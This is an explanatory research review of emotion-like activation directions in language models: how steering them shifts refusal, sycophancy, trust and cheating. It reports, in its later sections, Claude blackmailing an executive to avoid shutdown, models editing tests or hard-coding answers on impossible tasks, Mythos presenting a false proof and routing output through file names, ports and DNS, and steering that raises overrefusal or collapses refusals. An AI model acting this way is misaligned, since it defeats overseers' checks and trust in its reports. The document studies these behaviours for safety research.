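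Steering the model toward pain made it less likely to choose relief, whereas animals in pain usually try to end it. Offered a button that "relieves your pain" and one that did nothing, the steered model chose relief 56% of the time and the unsteered model 86%. When the researchers asked which of two buttons was better to press and which was worse, the steered model named the harmful button in answer to both questions on 52% of prompts. This looks more like damage to how the model weighs consequences than a wish to do harm. Tagliabue and colleagues compare the behavior to the passivity of animals in inescapable pain, but allow that steering may simply overload the model's decision-making.

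The effect appears only within a narrow range of steering strengths. At half the strength that produced it, most choices stayed close to normal, and at one and a half times that strength, they depended on which button came first. Without steering, ordinary abuse did not produce the effect. In 140 conversations where users insulted, gaslit or dismissed the model, it chose the deletion button in none of 560 first choices. The pain direction is active in such conversations, so its natural activity is apparently too weak to disrupt the model's choices this way, or has a different effect from an added vector. Removing the direction left replies to hostile users essentially unchanged in 24 of 25 models, though those replies already showed little distress.

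Berg and Kaiser found behaviour closer to relief-seeking with their broader direction. They told OLMo-2-32B that an unspecified "adjustment" to its internals was active, let it write under steering and gave it a tool to control the adjustment. The model regularly removed unpleasant steering, more often at higher doses and more often than it removed random directions. It showed no tendency to add pleasant steering. When Tagliabue and colleagues tried a version of this procedure on the same model with the pain direction, the model used the reset tool on only 2–5% of turns, less often than with random directions.

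When the model removes an imposed state, it comes closer than anywhere else in these experiments to treating that state as its own problem. A simpler explanation is that a model trained to write helpful replies may undo the steering because it makes the replies worse. Unpleasant steering makes text bleak, and the model could read what it had written under it. Repeating the test with fixed text, as in the zone experiment, would help to separate these explanations.

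### Learning from reward in a maze

All the directions so far come from descriptions of emotion. In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) tried to find one from reward and punishment alone. They used reinforcement learning to train language models to move through a maze made of emoji with no obvious emotional associations. In one version, reaching a ruler earned a reward, reaching a card index brought a penalty, and receipts were neutral. They averaged the activations separately for moves that led to the rewarded emoji and moves that led to the punished one, and obtained a direction for each.

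The two directions were roughly opposite, and emotion words lined up along them from pleasant to unpleasant. Directions extracted the same way before the maze training showed little of this structure. The result held when the researchers swapped the emoji, so it did not depend on a hidden preference for rulers. Steering with the directions changed the tone of the model's text, its confidence, how often it backtracked while reasoning and whether it refused requests. The same steering worked on models that had not been trained on the maze, including one that had only been pretrained. Han and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made use of an axis that the models already had.

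The researchers call it a functional welfare axis, meaning an estimate of how well or badly the system is doing relative to its goals. Outside the maze, it distinguished correct from incorrect answers to mathematics and general knowledge questions, even among answers given with similar confidence.

The maze result is better evidence of a link to the model's own activity than a fear direction from fiction, because the maze contains no frightened character or unhappy user, and the reward depended on the model's own moves. It does not yet show that the direction is reserved for the model. The axis existed before the maze training and was presumably useful for predicting human text, where things constantly go well or badly for other people. A good test would compare the model's own wrong answer with a user's equally wrong answer, and the model's failure at a task with a character's failure. If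 the axis moved equally in all these cases, it would be a general representation of success and failure that reinforcement learning had put to use.

For norm following, the more serious difficulty is that goals and rules can conflict. A model that passes a test by cheating does well as measured by reward, so this kind of axis might represent the violation as a good outcome.

### Can a model notice an emotion that someone has added?

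If an emotion belonged to the model in a fuller sense, the model might be able to notice it. Lindsey (2026) ran the original test of this kind in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, adding the representation of a known concept to a model's activations and studying how this changed what the model reported about its own state. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sometimes noticed the addition and named the concept correctly, but Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and dependent on context.

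Kalfus (2026), in *Kimi's Room (Preliminary Results)*, adapted the idea to emotions in two open models, Qwen3-32B and Kimi K2.6. Kalfus wanted to see whether a model convinced that it cannot feel would still report something after an injection.

1. Kalfus gave the model a 975-word argument that language models cannot feel emotion and asked whether it agreed. Both models did, and Kalfus kept that reply for all the tests. A fine-tuned version of Qwen learned the same view from 1,200 of its own answers, without the argument in front of it.
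2. The model received an unrelated question, such as how a doorknob latch works, together with a fixed answer written in advance.
3. While the model processed that answer, Kalfus added an emotion direction, a control direction or nothing.
4. With the steering off, Kalfus asked the model whether it had felt anything.

The doorknob question matters because steering during the final answer would directly push the model toward emotional words. The fixed text also prevents the model from inferring its state from its own gloomy prose. For comparison, Kalfus ran the models without the argument. Kalfus also fine-tuned Qwen in the same way on the view that it can't count letters, to control for the effects of training a model to deny an ability.

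Kalfus suggests that the results perhaps show some internal effect of emotional introspection, but draws no conclusion about consciousness. Even this weaker reading is uncertain, because the persuasion relied on one reply per model and only Qwen was fine-tuned. The zone experiment also shows that steering over fixed text leaves a trace in the cache that can influence later output. Injecting sadness might therefore make a sad answer more likely at step 4 without the model detecting anything, much as it made a zone less attractive to people who had never been there.

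Research on injected concepts in general has had similar problems. *Introspection or entropy?* tested 14 open models and traced shifts in their yes-or-no answers to how confident they were before the injection. A model that would firmly answer "no" can shift toward "yes" because a disturbance has lowered its confidence, even if it has not detected the injection. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of such experiments, repeated several on a wide range of models and found the results messy. Shiller concludes that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection in open models, and that companies with access to stronger models now have to show that theirs are different.

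## Do emotion directions change whether a model refuses or agrees?

Steering a model along emotion directions can change how often it refuses requests and how often it agrees with users. It is harder to tell whether the model follows its rules better as a result. Extra refusals are an improvement only if the model still answers harmless requests and its behavior has changed as well as its wording.

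### Arousal, valence and refusal

Sun and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments, using Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. For each of the 27 emotions in GoEmotions, they subtracted the model's average activation on neutral comments from its average on comments with that emotion. They also had the model rate each emotion word for valence and arousal on scales from −1 to 1. For example, Llama rated excitement 0.87 for valence and 0.93 for arousal, and sadness −0.80 and −0.60. They then fitted two perpendicular directions so that the emotions' positions along them matched these ratings as closely as possible. In Llama, the correlation was 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal.

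Lowering arousal could push the model toward something closer to dejection than to calm, because GoEmotions has no category for calm and Llama rated only sadness and disappointment below zero for arousal. Lowering arousal also had little effect on the tone of ordinary writing. At full strength, it reduced a classifier's arousal score for Llama's text by only 0.16 on a five-point scale, while raising arousal increased the score by 0.50.

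Lowering arousal raised Llama's refusals from 20% to 86% on OKTest, a set of harmless questions that can look dangerous, which is used to detect unnecessary refusals. Raising arousal cut refusals of harmful requests on HarmBench from 87% to 5%. Random directions changed refusals by no more than 2–3 percentage points, so the axes do affect something that matters for refusal. But neither change is an improvement, because the model refused most harmless questions in the first case and few harmful requests in the second.

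These two figures also come from strengths at which much of the output had degraded. Strength here means the length of the vector that Sun and colleagues added at every layer, so it can't be compared with strengths given as a fraction of the activation. At 0.45, the strongest setting for Llama, between 29% and 71% of replies under arousal steering did not resemble normal output. A garbled reply is neither a refusal nor help, so a refusal rate of 5% does not mean that Llama complied with the other 95% of harmful requests. At strengths up to 0.20, less than 2% of replies had degraded, and the effect on HarmBench was modest. Llama refused 86.5% of requests without steering, 91.5% at −0.20 and 82.5% at +0.10.

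The table shows how often each model refused HarmBench requests at six strengths of arousal steering, with the share of degraded replies in brackets.

| Model | −3.00 | −0.45 | 0 | +0.45 | +1.00 | +3.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | about 94% | 86.5% | about 5% | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.0% (0.5%) | 90.0% (3.5%) | 89.5% (2.0%) | 87.5% (1.5%) | 87.0% (4.5%) | 67.0% (17.0%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 95.5% (0.5%) | 91.5% (1.5%) | 89.5% (1.0%) | 87.0% (0.5%) | 79.5% (0.5%) | 67.0% (0.5%) |

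The Qwen3 models needed about seven times the strength that Llama did, and even then their refusal rates never fell below 67%. But Qwen3-14B provides the best evidence in the table. Its refusal rate fell by more than 20 percentage points while nearly all its replies stayed normal, so garbled text cannot explain the drop.

Valence had less consistent effects. On XSTest, another set of harmless requests, steering toward unpleasant valence raised Llama's refusals from 8% to 55%, and steering toward pleasant valence lowered them to 2%. On other benchmarks, the effect of the same steering had no consistent direction.

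Sun and colleagues also steered Llama with six individual emotions, and all six made it refuse more. At a strength of 0.20, refusal rates on HarmBench were 95.5% with joy, 94.0% with excitement and 96.0% with sadness. These results are difficult to reconcile with the valence and arousal axes. Llama rates joy and excitement as both pleasant and high in arousal, so adding either should have made it refuse less. Sun and colleagues attribute the size of the effects to each emotion's mixture of valence and arousal, but this doesn't explain why joy increases refusals as sadness does.

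A more likely explanation is a problem Jeong ran into with small models. Directions measured against neutral text all share a general emotional component, and this component may raise refusals. The valence and arousal axes lack it because Sun and colleagues removed the average of all the emotions before fitting those axes. Steering can also disturb refusals for reasons unrelated to emotion. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), even steering with a vector for shorter answers made Qwen2.5-7B more likely to comply with harmful requests.

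#### One axis for refusing and agreeing?

Sun and colleagues measured sycophancy with three sets of multiple-choice questions in which the user states an opinion before asking. On questions about politics, Llama sided with the user 78% of the time without steering, 61% with arousal lowered by 0.30 and 84% with arousal raised by the same amount. Lowering arousal also reduced agreement from 97% to 84% on questions from a survey of language researchers. On philosophical questions, agreement ranged only from 65% to 71%. Steering along random directions had almost no effect.

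Making the activations more unpleasant further reduced agreement with the user on the political questions, to 47%. A model that picked at random between two answers would agree half the time, so the steered model may have stopped deferring to the user, or its answers may no longer have depended much on the question.

More arousal meant fewer refusals and more agreement, so Sun and colleagues propose that a single axis controls both. But arousal is not the only direction that has this kind of effect on agreement. Subtracting the fear vector at the same strength lowered political agreement to 57.2%, slightly below the 60.6% for arousal. Agreement and refusal can also change separately. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal* (2026) describes an intervention on SAE features that made three Qwen3.5 models less sycophantic but did not consistently improve their refusals of harmful requests. Random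 directions sometimes raised refusals as much as the intervention did, or more. If willingness to please explained both behaviours, reducing sycophancy should also have improved refusals.

### Does steering work by changing words?

Sun and colleagues explain their results by word choice, an account they call lexical mediation. Llama's refusals are formulaic. The first word is "I" in 83.4% of refusals and 4.6% of compliant replies, and "I can't" appears in 77.1% of refusals and in no compliant reply. Compliant replies more often begin with "Here" or "Yes". On this account, lowering arousal makes "I" and "can't" more likely and "Here" less likely. A reply that starts like a refusal usually becomes one, because the model continues from the words it has already written. Emotion steering would then change how often the model refuses without affecting how it assesses the request.

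A model stores a vector for every token in its vocabulary and scores each token as the next word by comparing its vector with the final residual stream, using the same calculation as a probe. Adding an emotion direction to the residual stream therefore raises the scores of tokens whose vectors point the same way. Sun and colleagues found that typical refusal words average −0.011 on the valence axis and −0.007 on the arousal axis, while compliance words average +0.012 on valence and about 0 on arousal.

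These differences have the right sign but look far too small to explain the measured effect. Adding an arousal vector of length 0.30 just before the final scoring would change the gap between the two groups of words by 0.30 × 0.007, or about 0.002. If Llama simply carried forward the additions from all 32 layers, the gap would change by about 0.07. Sun and colleagues measured a change of 5.63 at this strength. This estimate is rough because the model rescales its activations before scoring, but rescaling is unlikely to account for a factor of 80. Most of the effect must come from what the later layers compute from the altered activations.

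The two groups of words also differ about three times as much in valence as in arousal, which fits Hollowell's finding that word vectors carry more about valence than about arousal. Going by these averages, steering along valence should have affected refusals more consistently, but steering along arousal did. Sun and colleagues also report an angle between the groups that points mainly along arousal, which does not fit their averages. When they switched off the 500 neurons that most strongly promote refusal words, refusals fell by only about 5%. Steering may well affect the output through words like "can't", but the emotional tone of those words doesn't seem to be the reason.

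#### From log-odds to refusals

The figure of 5.63 is a change in log-odds, which compare the two groups of words at the start of the reply:

L = log(total probability of refusal words) − log(total probability of compliance words)

When L is 0, both groups are equally likely, and each increase of 1 multiplies the odds of a refusal word by about 2.7. Raising arousal by 0.30 lowered L by 5.63 on HarmBench, which divides the odds by about 280. However, the refusal rate fell only from 86.5% to 59.5%, and a refusal word was still the most likely first word for 68% of the requests, down from 91%.

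Many requests start with such a large margin toward refusal that steering doesn't flip them. Suppose L is 6.9 for a request, so that refusal words are about 1,000 times as likely as compliance words. Steering that subtracts 5.63 leaves L at 1.27, so refusal words are still about 3.6 times as likely and have 78% of the probability that the two groups share. For a request that starts at 3, where refusal words have 95%, the same steering lowers L to −2.63 and their share to 7%.

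A change in the refusal rate therefore depends on the requests as well as the steering. The same direction will seem to have a large effect on a benchmark full of borderline requests and little effect on one full of flagrant requests. Two models can also differ in their refusal rates under steering because one started with wider margins between refusing and agreeing, which could partly explain why the Qwen3 models seemed so much more robust than Llama.

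#### Freezing 21 words

Sun and colleagues tested lexical mediation by stopping the model from adjusting its scores for typical refusal and compliance words. They recorded Llama's scores for 21 such words at the first position in the reply, then used those scores at every later position. As a control, they did the same with 21 random words. The table gives the refusal rates on HarmBench.

| | Nothing frozen | 21 random words frozen | 21 typical words frozen |
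|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 86.5% | 86.5% | 26.0% |
| Arousal lowered by 0.10 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 44.0% |

Steering raised the refusal rate from 86.5% to 90% when the 21 words were free, and from 26% to 44% when they were frozen. Freezing the words therefore lowered the baseline without removing the steering effect. The paper concludes that steering operates through these words, but it bases this on the claim that freezing them made both the baseline and the steering effect collapse. A rate of 26% has more room to rise than one of 86.5%, but even in log-odds, which correct for this, the effect is more than twice as large with the words frozen (0.80 compared with 0.34).

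The recorded scores may explain the difference, but the paper does not specify whether they came from a steered run. They probably did, because Sun and colleagues added the arousal vector at every token. Steering at this strength raised the log-odds of refusal words at the first position, where the scores were recorded, by 1.89. If the recorded scores included that increase, the freeze reapplied it at each later position, and the 18 points are compatible with lexical mediation. If the scores came from an unsteered run, they were the same in both rows of the table, and the extra refusals must have arisen in some other way, perhaps through refusal words outside the 21 or through a change in how the model represented the request. Recording the scores without steering and using them in a steered run would settle the question. A refusal rate near 26% would support lexical mediation, and one near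 44% would count against it.

The collapse of the baseline is also less informative than it looks, because freezing words can reduce recognisable refusals whatever computation led up to them. For example, if "can't" is frozen, its score stays low because it was recorded at the first word of the reply, where "can't" is unlikely. A reply that begins with "I" can then hardly continue with "can't". Random words are a weak control for this, since most words rarely appear in a reply and freezing them has little effect. Freezing 21 equally common words unrelated to refusal would be a fairer comparison.

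Sun and colleagues say that word choice need not be the only mechanism. Emotion steering might also bypass a separate mechanism for refusal. Researchers can find a refusal direction by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests, and in Llama only about 6% of that direction's length lies in the plane of valence and arousal. Subtracting the refusal direction at a strength of 0.30 reduced refusals on HarmBench to 2%, while raising arousal by the same amount reduced them to 59.5%. Emotion steering is therefore a weaker and mostly separate way to change refusal. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) warns that an added vector may not act through the pathway the model uses for ordinary input.

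### Distressed users and harmless requests

Researchers can test the effect of emotional wording with ordinary input, without changing the model's activations. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) put a calm or distressed opening before each of 512 requests, half of them harmful, and left the request itself unchanged. A calm opening might be "My thoughts are calm. I feel balanced." A distressed one might be "My thoughts are racing. I feel deeply distressed." A human rater and GPT-4o scored the distressed versions 2.73 points higher for distress on a five-point scale. They also checked 64 complete pairs and found none in which the opening changed the aim of the request or made a harmless one harmful.

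The distressed openings raised refusals of harmless requests from 17.19% to 21.35% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.25% to 22.91% in Qwen3-8B. Miao and colleagues also calculated the log-odds of refusal words at the start of the reply, using a method similar to Sun and colleagues', and found that they rose by 0.73 in Llama and 3.23 in Qwen3. Activations also moved along a refusal direction that the team had found using only the calm requests. The team proposes a remedy based on undoing part of this movement, which lowered refusals somewhat in both models.

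The result for Llama is small, about five of the 128 harmless requests in the test. Subtracting a random direction from Llama's activations during the calm requests changed the refusal rate more, from 17.19% to 11.46%. The result for Qwen3 is more convincing, but it depends on what counts as a refusal. When the team sorted the replies to distressed users by hand, they found that Qwen3 had left only 18 of the 128 requests (14%) unanswered.

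Distressed openings changed how the models treated harmless requests, but for harmful requests there was no consistent shift in the activations, the first words or the complete replies. Llama complied with no harmful request after either kind of opening, and Qwen3 complied with 1.56% after calm openings and 0.52% after distressed ones, so refusals could hardly rise. The experiment does show that distress did not weaken these refusals.

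Sun and colleagues' account implies that distress should have opposing effects on refusals, since its unpleasantness tends to raise them and its high arousal lowers them. Refusals rose in Miao and colleagues' experiment, as they did when Sun and colleagues added each of their six emotions to Llama. Both results fit the idea that moving away from neutral text raises refusals, whatever the emotion. A next step would be to test joyful openings, which Miao and colleagues did not do.

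The replies suggest a less mechanical explanation. The shift toward refusal could come from the model's estimate of the user's situation, with no emotion-like state of its own involved. Llama explained to a calm user how to write a story involving a deception. When a distressed user asked the same thing, it declined and recommended a mental health professional. Qwen3 wrote a story about a heroin user for a calm person, but told an anxious one that such a story could be harmful and suggested they consider seeking help. Miao and colleagues count these as unnecessary refusals, and Llama's plainly was. But a person's distress is also information about the risks of answering. A human volunteer on a helpline might hesitate over the heroin story too, without feeling distressed.

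### Why do pleasant emotions make models agree?

In Claude, pleasant emotion directions increased sycophancy. In *The Geometry of Yes*, a July 2026 blog post, Das looked for the reason in Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B. Developers train assistants partly on human approval, so a model's representation of happiness might overlap with a representation of wanting to please, and the second representation might cause the sycophancy.

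Das built a direction for each emotion from 600 stories, then averaged the directions in groups. The "positive" direction was the average of happy, loving and proud, and the "compliance" direction was the average of approval-seeking, validation-seeking and people-pleasing. Das then steered the models while they answered 100 prompts in which a user presented a delusion, a bad business idea, a pseudoscientific claim or something similarly doubtful. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged separately whether each reply endorsed the user's claim and whether its tone was warm, neutral or harsh.

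Without steering, Qwen endorsed about 20% of the claims and Gemma about 17%. Both the positive and the compliance direction raised these rates. At the highest strengths, the compliance direction raised them to about 80% in Qwen and 62% in Gemma. But the compliance direction had a similarity of more than 0.7 with pleasant emotion in both models, so this result does not show whether compliance or pleasant emotion caused the increase.

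To separate them, Das subtracted from each direction the part that lay along the other. For example, suppose the positive direction is (1, 0) and the compliance direction is (0.74, 0.67). Subtracting the part of compliance that lies along the positive direction, (0.74, 0), leaves (0, 0.67), or (0, 1) once scaled to length 1. Steering with this remainder changes whatever is specific to compliance without changing the component along the positive direction.

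After Das removed from each direction the part it shared with the other, the positive direction still increased sycophancy but the compliance direction did not. In Qwen, the compliance direction left the rate at about 18%, which with 100 prompts is no different from the starting rate of about 20%. It is therefore safer to conclude that the direction had lost its effect than that the effect had reversed, as Das describes. Das does not report a comparison with random directions, which would show how much any vector of this size disturbs the models' judgement. Still, the results count against the idea that approval-seeking makes happy models sycophantic.

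These results also suggest that pleasant steering does more than produce agreement by making friendly words more likely (lexical mediation). If that were the whole explanation, a warm tone and agreement should go together, but the compliance remainder kept replies warm without making them more sycophantic. Das leaves open what else the positive direction adds, but suggests that training may have tied a pleasant tone to giving way in disagreements.

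Steering away from the positive direction had less consistent effects. In Das's experiments, Qwen became less sycophantic and harsher, much as Claude had, but Gemma did not become harsh at any strength. The type of question matters too. In Sun and colleagues' multiple-choice survey of language researchers, making Llama's activations more pleasant reduced agreement with the user from 97% to 85%, the opposite of Das's result in open-ended conversations.

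Emotion steering hardly changes some models' answers. In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues steered three models with emotion vectors while the models answered a German questionnaire that helps voters choose a party. Qwen 2.5 7B gave fixed answers to 89% of the policy statements and Gemma 2 9B to 95%. Mistral 7B's answers were more flexible. Pleasant emotions moved them to the left and unpleasant ones to the right, but the ranking of the parties stayed the same in all 84 steered conditions. A null result for one model may therefore show only that its answers were too fixed for steering to change.

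### Effects at natural strength

These steering experiments don't show whether emotion directions affect behaviour at the levels they reach without intervention. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) measured this for trust in *Social Priors*, using models that already differed in both behaviour and emotional activations.

They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on thousands of invented documents about people who use AI assistants. In one set, the users mostly wanted to help others. In another, they mostly wanted to exploit them. The models then played a game in which they had $10 and could send some of it to another player. The amount tripled on the way, and the other player could return part of it or nothing. The copy trained on helpful users sent an average of $5.74 and the copy trained on exploitative users $4.08, a gap of $1.66. (These are averages over the probabilities that each model gave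 to the answers from 0 to 10.)

The distrustful copy also scored about 3.6 standard deviations higher on a direction for negative emotion, which combined anger, disgust, fear and sadness and subtracted joy. Kumar and colleagues steered a model along this direction by up to four times the natural difference between the copies, both toward and away from negative emotion, and the amounts it sent changed by at most $0.13. If negative emotion had made the model distrustful, steering by the natural difference alone should have changed them by about $1.66. A monitor that saw only the difference in scores might well report that negative emotion had caused the distrust, which the steering results don't support.

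Stronger steering, at about 80 times the natural difference, did reverse the order, so that the copy trained on exploitative users sent more than the other. Testing only at that strength would have made negative emotion appear to have a powerful effect on trust. Kumar and colleagues say that steering so far beyond the natural difference cannot isolate what caused the original difference.

The near-null result applies to one combined direction at three neighbouring layers. Strong steering with disgust alone shifted one copy's endorsement of its learned beliefs by up to 36 points, although the team did not match that steering to natural levels. Emotional training text may also have some effect of its own. A copy trained on stories of bad luck that was nobody's fault sent $2.50, where the original model sent $3.50. Refusing a harmful request is also closer to following a rule than sending money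 to a stranger, which is a matter of judgement, so emotion could still matter more for refusal.

Sun and colleagues placed 15 unhappy sentences, such as "Your friend Bob is sick", before requests to Llama. The sentence with the largest effect on the activations moved them by −0.11 in valence and −0.07 in arousal, and refusals rose by 30%. Steering arousal by −0.10 at every layer, if anything a larger disturbance, raised refusals on HarmBench by only 3.5 points. The comparison is loose because refusals on HarmBench had little room to rise and the sentence changed valence as well as arousal. But each of the 15 sentences also gave the model a misfortune to respond to, which may have changed its replies more than the small shift in valence and arousal did.

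## Does desperation make a model cheat?

Cheating often follows a series of failed attempts, so researchers can track an emotion direction as the failures accumulate and see what the model does next. In Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, activation along a desperation direction rose before the model cheated on programming tasks. Steering towards desperation increased the cheating rate from 5% to 70%, according to *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026). Steering towards calm made cheating rarer.

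The programming tasks had requirements that no honest solution could meet. The Decoder describes one in which Claude had to write a function that added up a list of numbers in an unrealistically short time. Activation along the desperation direction rose steadily as Claude's attempts failed. Claude then noticed that all the test cases shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests without solving the general problem. Tarre (2026) reports in *Anthropic finds emotion patterns shape Claude's behaviour* that activation peaked when the model considered a workaround.

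In a second test, Claude worked as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from emails that the company was about to shut it down and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Goldenberg and Gross report that strengthening desperation while suppressing calm raised this to 72%, and that steering the opposite way lowered it to 0%. Jhaveri and colleagues attribute the 72% to desperation alone. If Anthropic changed both at once, the figure may overstate the effect of desperation alone. Anthropic ran this experiment on an early, unreleased version of the model, and the released version rarely blackmails.

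Tarre recounts that the desperation direction first became active in this test when Claude read desperate emails from other characters. It tracked Claude's own position only later, as the model decided how to respond, and fell again once Claude had sent its message. A high reading early in the run would therefore have reflected the other characters' desperation, and only the later reading could have been related to Claude's choice.

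Other emotions had less straightforward effects. Moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail, but under strong steering Claude revealed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage. The blackmail rate can therefore fall while the conduct gets worse. Steering towards happiness and steering towards sadness both reduced blackmail. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) points out that unpleasantness alone therefore can't explain the effect of desperation, and that the researchers never steered along the valence axis itself. Perhaps many kinds of disturbance make a calculated scheme less likely, in which case we can learn little about happiness or sadness from these reductions.

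Desperation doesn't always lead to misconduct either. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, the neuroscientist Nicole Rust describes a case in which the desperation direction became active when Claude recognised that it had used much of its computing budget. Claude reasoned that it needed to be efficient and continued with the remaining tasks. In other settings, the same direction was active when the model took a coding shortcut and when it resorted to blackmail. The model's behaviour under pressure seems to have depended on what the setting allowed.

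Jhaveri and colleagues use the blackmail figures to argue that a model's goals do not fully explain its misconduct. If Claude blackmailed the executive to avoid a shutdown, the rate should depend on the strength of that goal and on how well Claude understood the situation. They argue that steering changed neither, yet the rate more than tripled. Their argument assumes that Claude understood the situation just as well under steering, which is doubtful. The desperation direction comes from stories about desperate people, who have usually run out of options. Adding it could make Claude underestimate its own options and resort to blackmail for that reason.

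### Cheating in a calm voice

When Anthropic strengthened desperation in the programming tests, Claude sometimes cheated in methodical prose with no trace of emotion. Weakening calm also increased cheating, but it made the text agitated. The Decoder quotes outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and "What if I'm supposed to CHEAT?", followed by celebration once the tests passed. Desperation and calm are therefore not simply two ends of one direction, because weakening calm would then be the same operation as strengthening desperation and would produce the same kind of text.

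That the model cheated while writing calmly also counts against the simplest version of lexical mediation, at least for this behaviour, because emotional words that never appeared in the text can't have led it to cheat. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, takes the result as evidence against desperation, because more of it should have made the model behave in a visibly desperate way, and suspects that the direction is a proxy for a representation of the situation. However, people under pressure can cheat without showing distress, and post-training may have taught Claude to write calmly whatever its activations represent. On either reading, someone who saw only the transcript would have missed the state that steering had induced.

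### The unprovable proof

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview tracks emotion directions during long tasks without steering the model. Directions such as "desperate" and "frustrated" became more active when the model repeatedly failed, often while it was stuck in reasoning loops. In some cases the increase came before undesirable behaviour such as reward hacking.

In one transcript, a user asked for a proof of an algebraic inequality that could not be proved. Mythos quickly noticed that the problem was underspecified, but tried to prove it anyway. The desperation reading rose steadily and stayed high while the model wrote "ugh" and "I'm stuck" and said it was giving up but kept going. The reading dropped when Mythos committed to a trivial version with the free variables set to zero. The model went over this approach 56 times, and the desperation reading spiked again when it briefly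 doubted that the approach would work. Towards the end, the readings for "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as Mythos confidently presented an incorrect proof.

The desperation reading fell when the model settled on a way to finish that did not solve the problem, so the direction seems to track whether the model has a path forward, legitimate or not. Peiris finds it odd that satisfaction would accompany a false proof if the directions are functional emotions, but a person who believed the proof would be satisfied with it too. We can't tell from the transcript whether Mythos believed the proof or had just reached the part of the task where a confident answer belongs.

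A second transcript ended differently. A user asked a simple question, but the tool Mythos needed to run commands returned no output. Frustration peaked during the first dozen failures, while the desperation reading rose gradually to a high level over 847 attempts. Mythos tried to work around the problem by writing its output into file names, opening network ports and sending information through the system that looks up internet addresses. One of its code comments read "This is getting desperate". It finally admitted that it could not answer the question and apologized.

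These are single transcripts, and Anthropic concludes only that representations of negative emotion may cause some undesirable behaviour. To learn whether desperation contributes to cheating or merely accompanies it, researchers need to run the same task repeatedly, with and without steering.

### A direction for tasks that go badly

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on three open models: Qwen3.6-27B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Google's Gemma-4-31B. They started from the premise that people often cheat when they are falling short of a goal, and wanted to know whether models have a comparable state and whether it is broader than desperation.

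Each model wrote short stories and dialogues about 50 tasks, such as tuning an old piano, repairing a leak or merging two versions of a program. In one set, the work advanced and problems had quick solutions. In the other, fixes broke something else, old obstacles returned and the remaining work grew. The prompt forbade emotional content and any statement about how the task was going, so the stories had to show this through events, such as a programmer watching the same test fail for the third time. The team then followed the method of the Claude study, but contrasted stories in which the task went badly with those in which it went well, and called the result the task badness direction.

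None of the stories involved cheating. If they had, the direction might simply have represented cheating, and it would be no surprise that steering against it reduced cheating.

To check what the direction tracked, the team showed the models messages saying that a fix had failed the tests for the Nth time and that the run had taken M seconds. Task badness rose with the number of failures, levelling off after about ten, but not with the number of seconds. In Qwen, the direction also promoted output words that described the work more than a feeling, including Chinese words for "attempt" and "unable", whereas the desperation direction promoted words for despair, panic and helplessness.

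The main test used *ImpossibleBench* (2025), a set of programming tasks altered so that a model can pass them only by cheating. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues chose tasks in which two of the tests' requirements contradicted each other and the instructions told the model not to modify the tests. The honest response was to report that the task was impossible, but models often edited the tests or wrote code that just returned the expected answers. *ImpossibleBench* found that stronger models generally cheated more.

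#### What happens before Qwen cheats

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues compared 48 runs in which Qwen cheated by editing the tests with 48 in which it failed honestly. Over the ten turns before the first edit, task badness rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the length of the residual stream. In the honest runs, it rose by 0.2 percentage points over a comparable stretch. The two groups began to differ about five turns before the first edit.

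The increase in task badness distinguished cheating runs better than its level did. In 85% of the cheating runs, task badness was higher in the last three turns before the edit than ten to twenty turns earlier. The size of this rise separated cheating from honest runs with a score of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. But 73% of the honest runs at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated, so no particular level made Qwen cheat, and a simple threshold would have flagged most of the honest runs.

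After Qwen edited the tests, task badness briefly peaked at 6.5%, then fell to 0.8% in the final turns, close to its level in runs on a solvable version of the task. In runs where Qwen failed honestly, it was still 5.6% at the end. Mythos's desperation fell similarly when it found its trivial proof. This pattern is bad for norm following because the unpleasant state ends when the model breaks the rule and continues when it doesn't, so the state seems more likely to encourage cheating than to deter it.

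#### Steering against it

On one impossible task, Qwen cheated in 97% of runs without steering. Subtracting task badness lowered this to 83% at a strength of 0.125 and to 39% at 0.25. On a second task, where Qwen cheated in 41% of runs, adding task badness raised cheating to 75% at a strength of 0.125 and to 87% at 0.25.

The table compares directions on the first task, each subtracted at a strength of 0.25. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues later split task badness into two parts, which are shown in the last two rows.

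| Direction subtracted | Runs in which Qwen cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Random | no change |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task impossibility | 80% |
| Task that is hard but progressing | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |
| Mood part of task badness | 33% |
| Task part of task badness | 70% |

Nostalgia is a more demanding control than the random direction. It has no obvious connection with failing tests, yet subtracting it reduced cheating by 14 points, so the drop to 80% from subtracting task impossibility is hardly evidence of an effect specific to that direction. Subtracting desperation reduced cheating clearly more than subtracting nostalgia, which supports the Claude result in a different model. Subtracting task badness reduced it much more still, so whatever pushes Qwen towards cheating is broader than desperation. When the team added the directions instead, task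 badness and desperation had nearly the same effect, raising cheating on the second task to 87% and 83% respectively.

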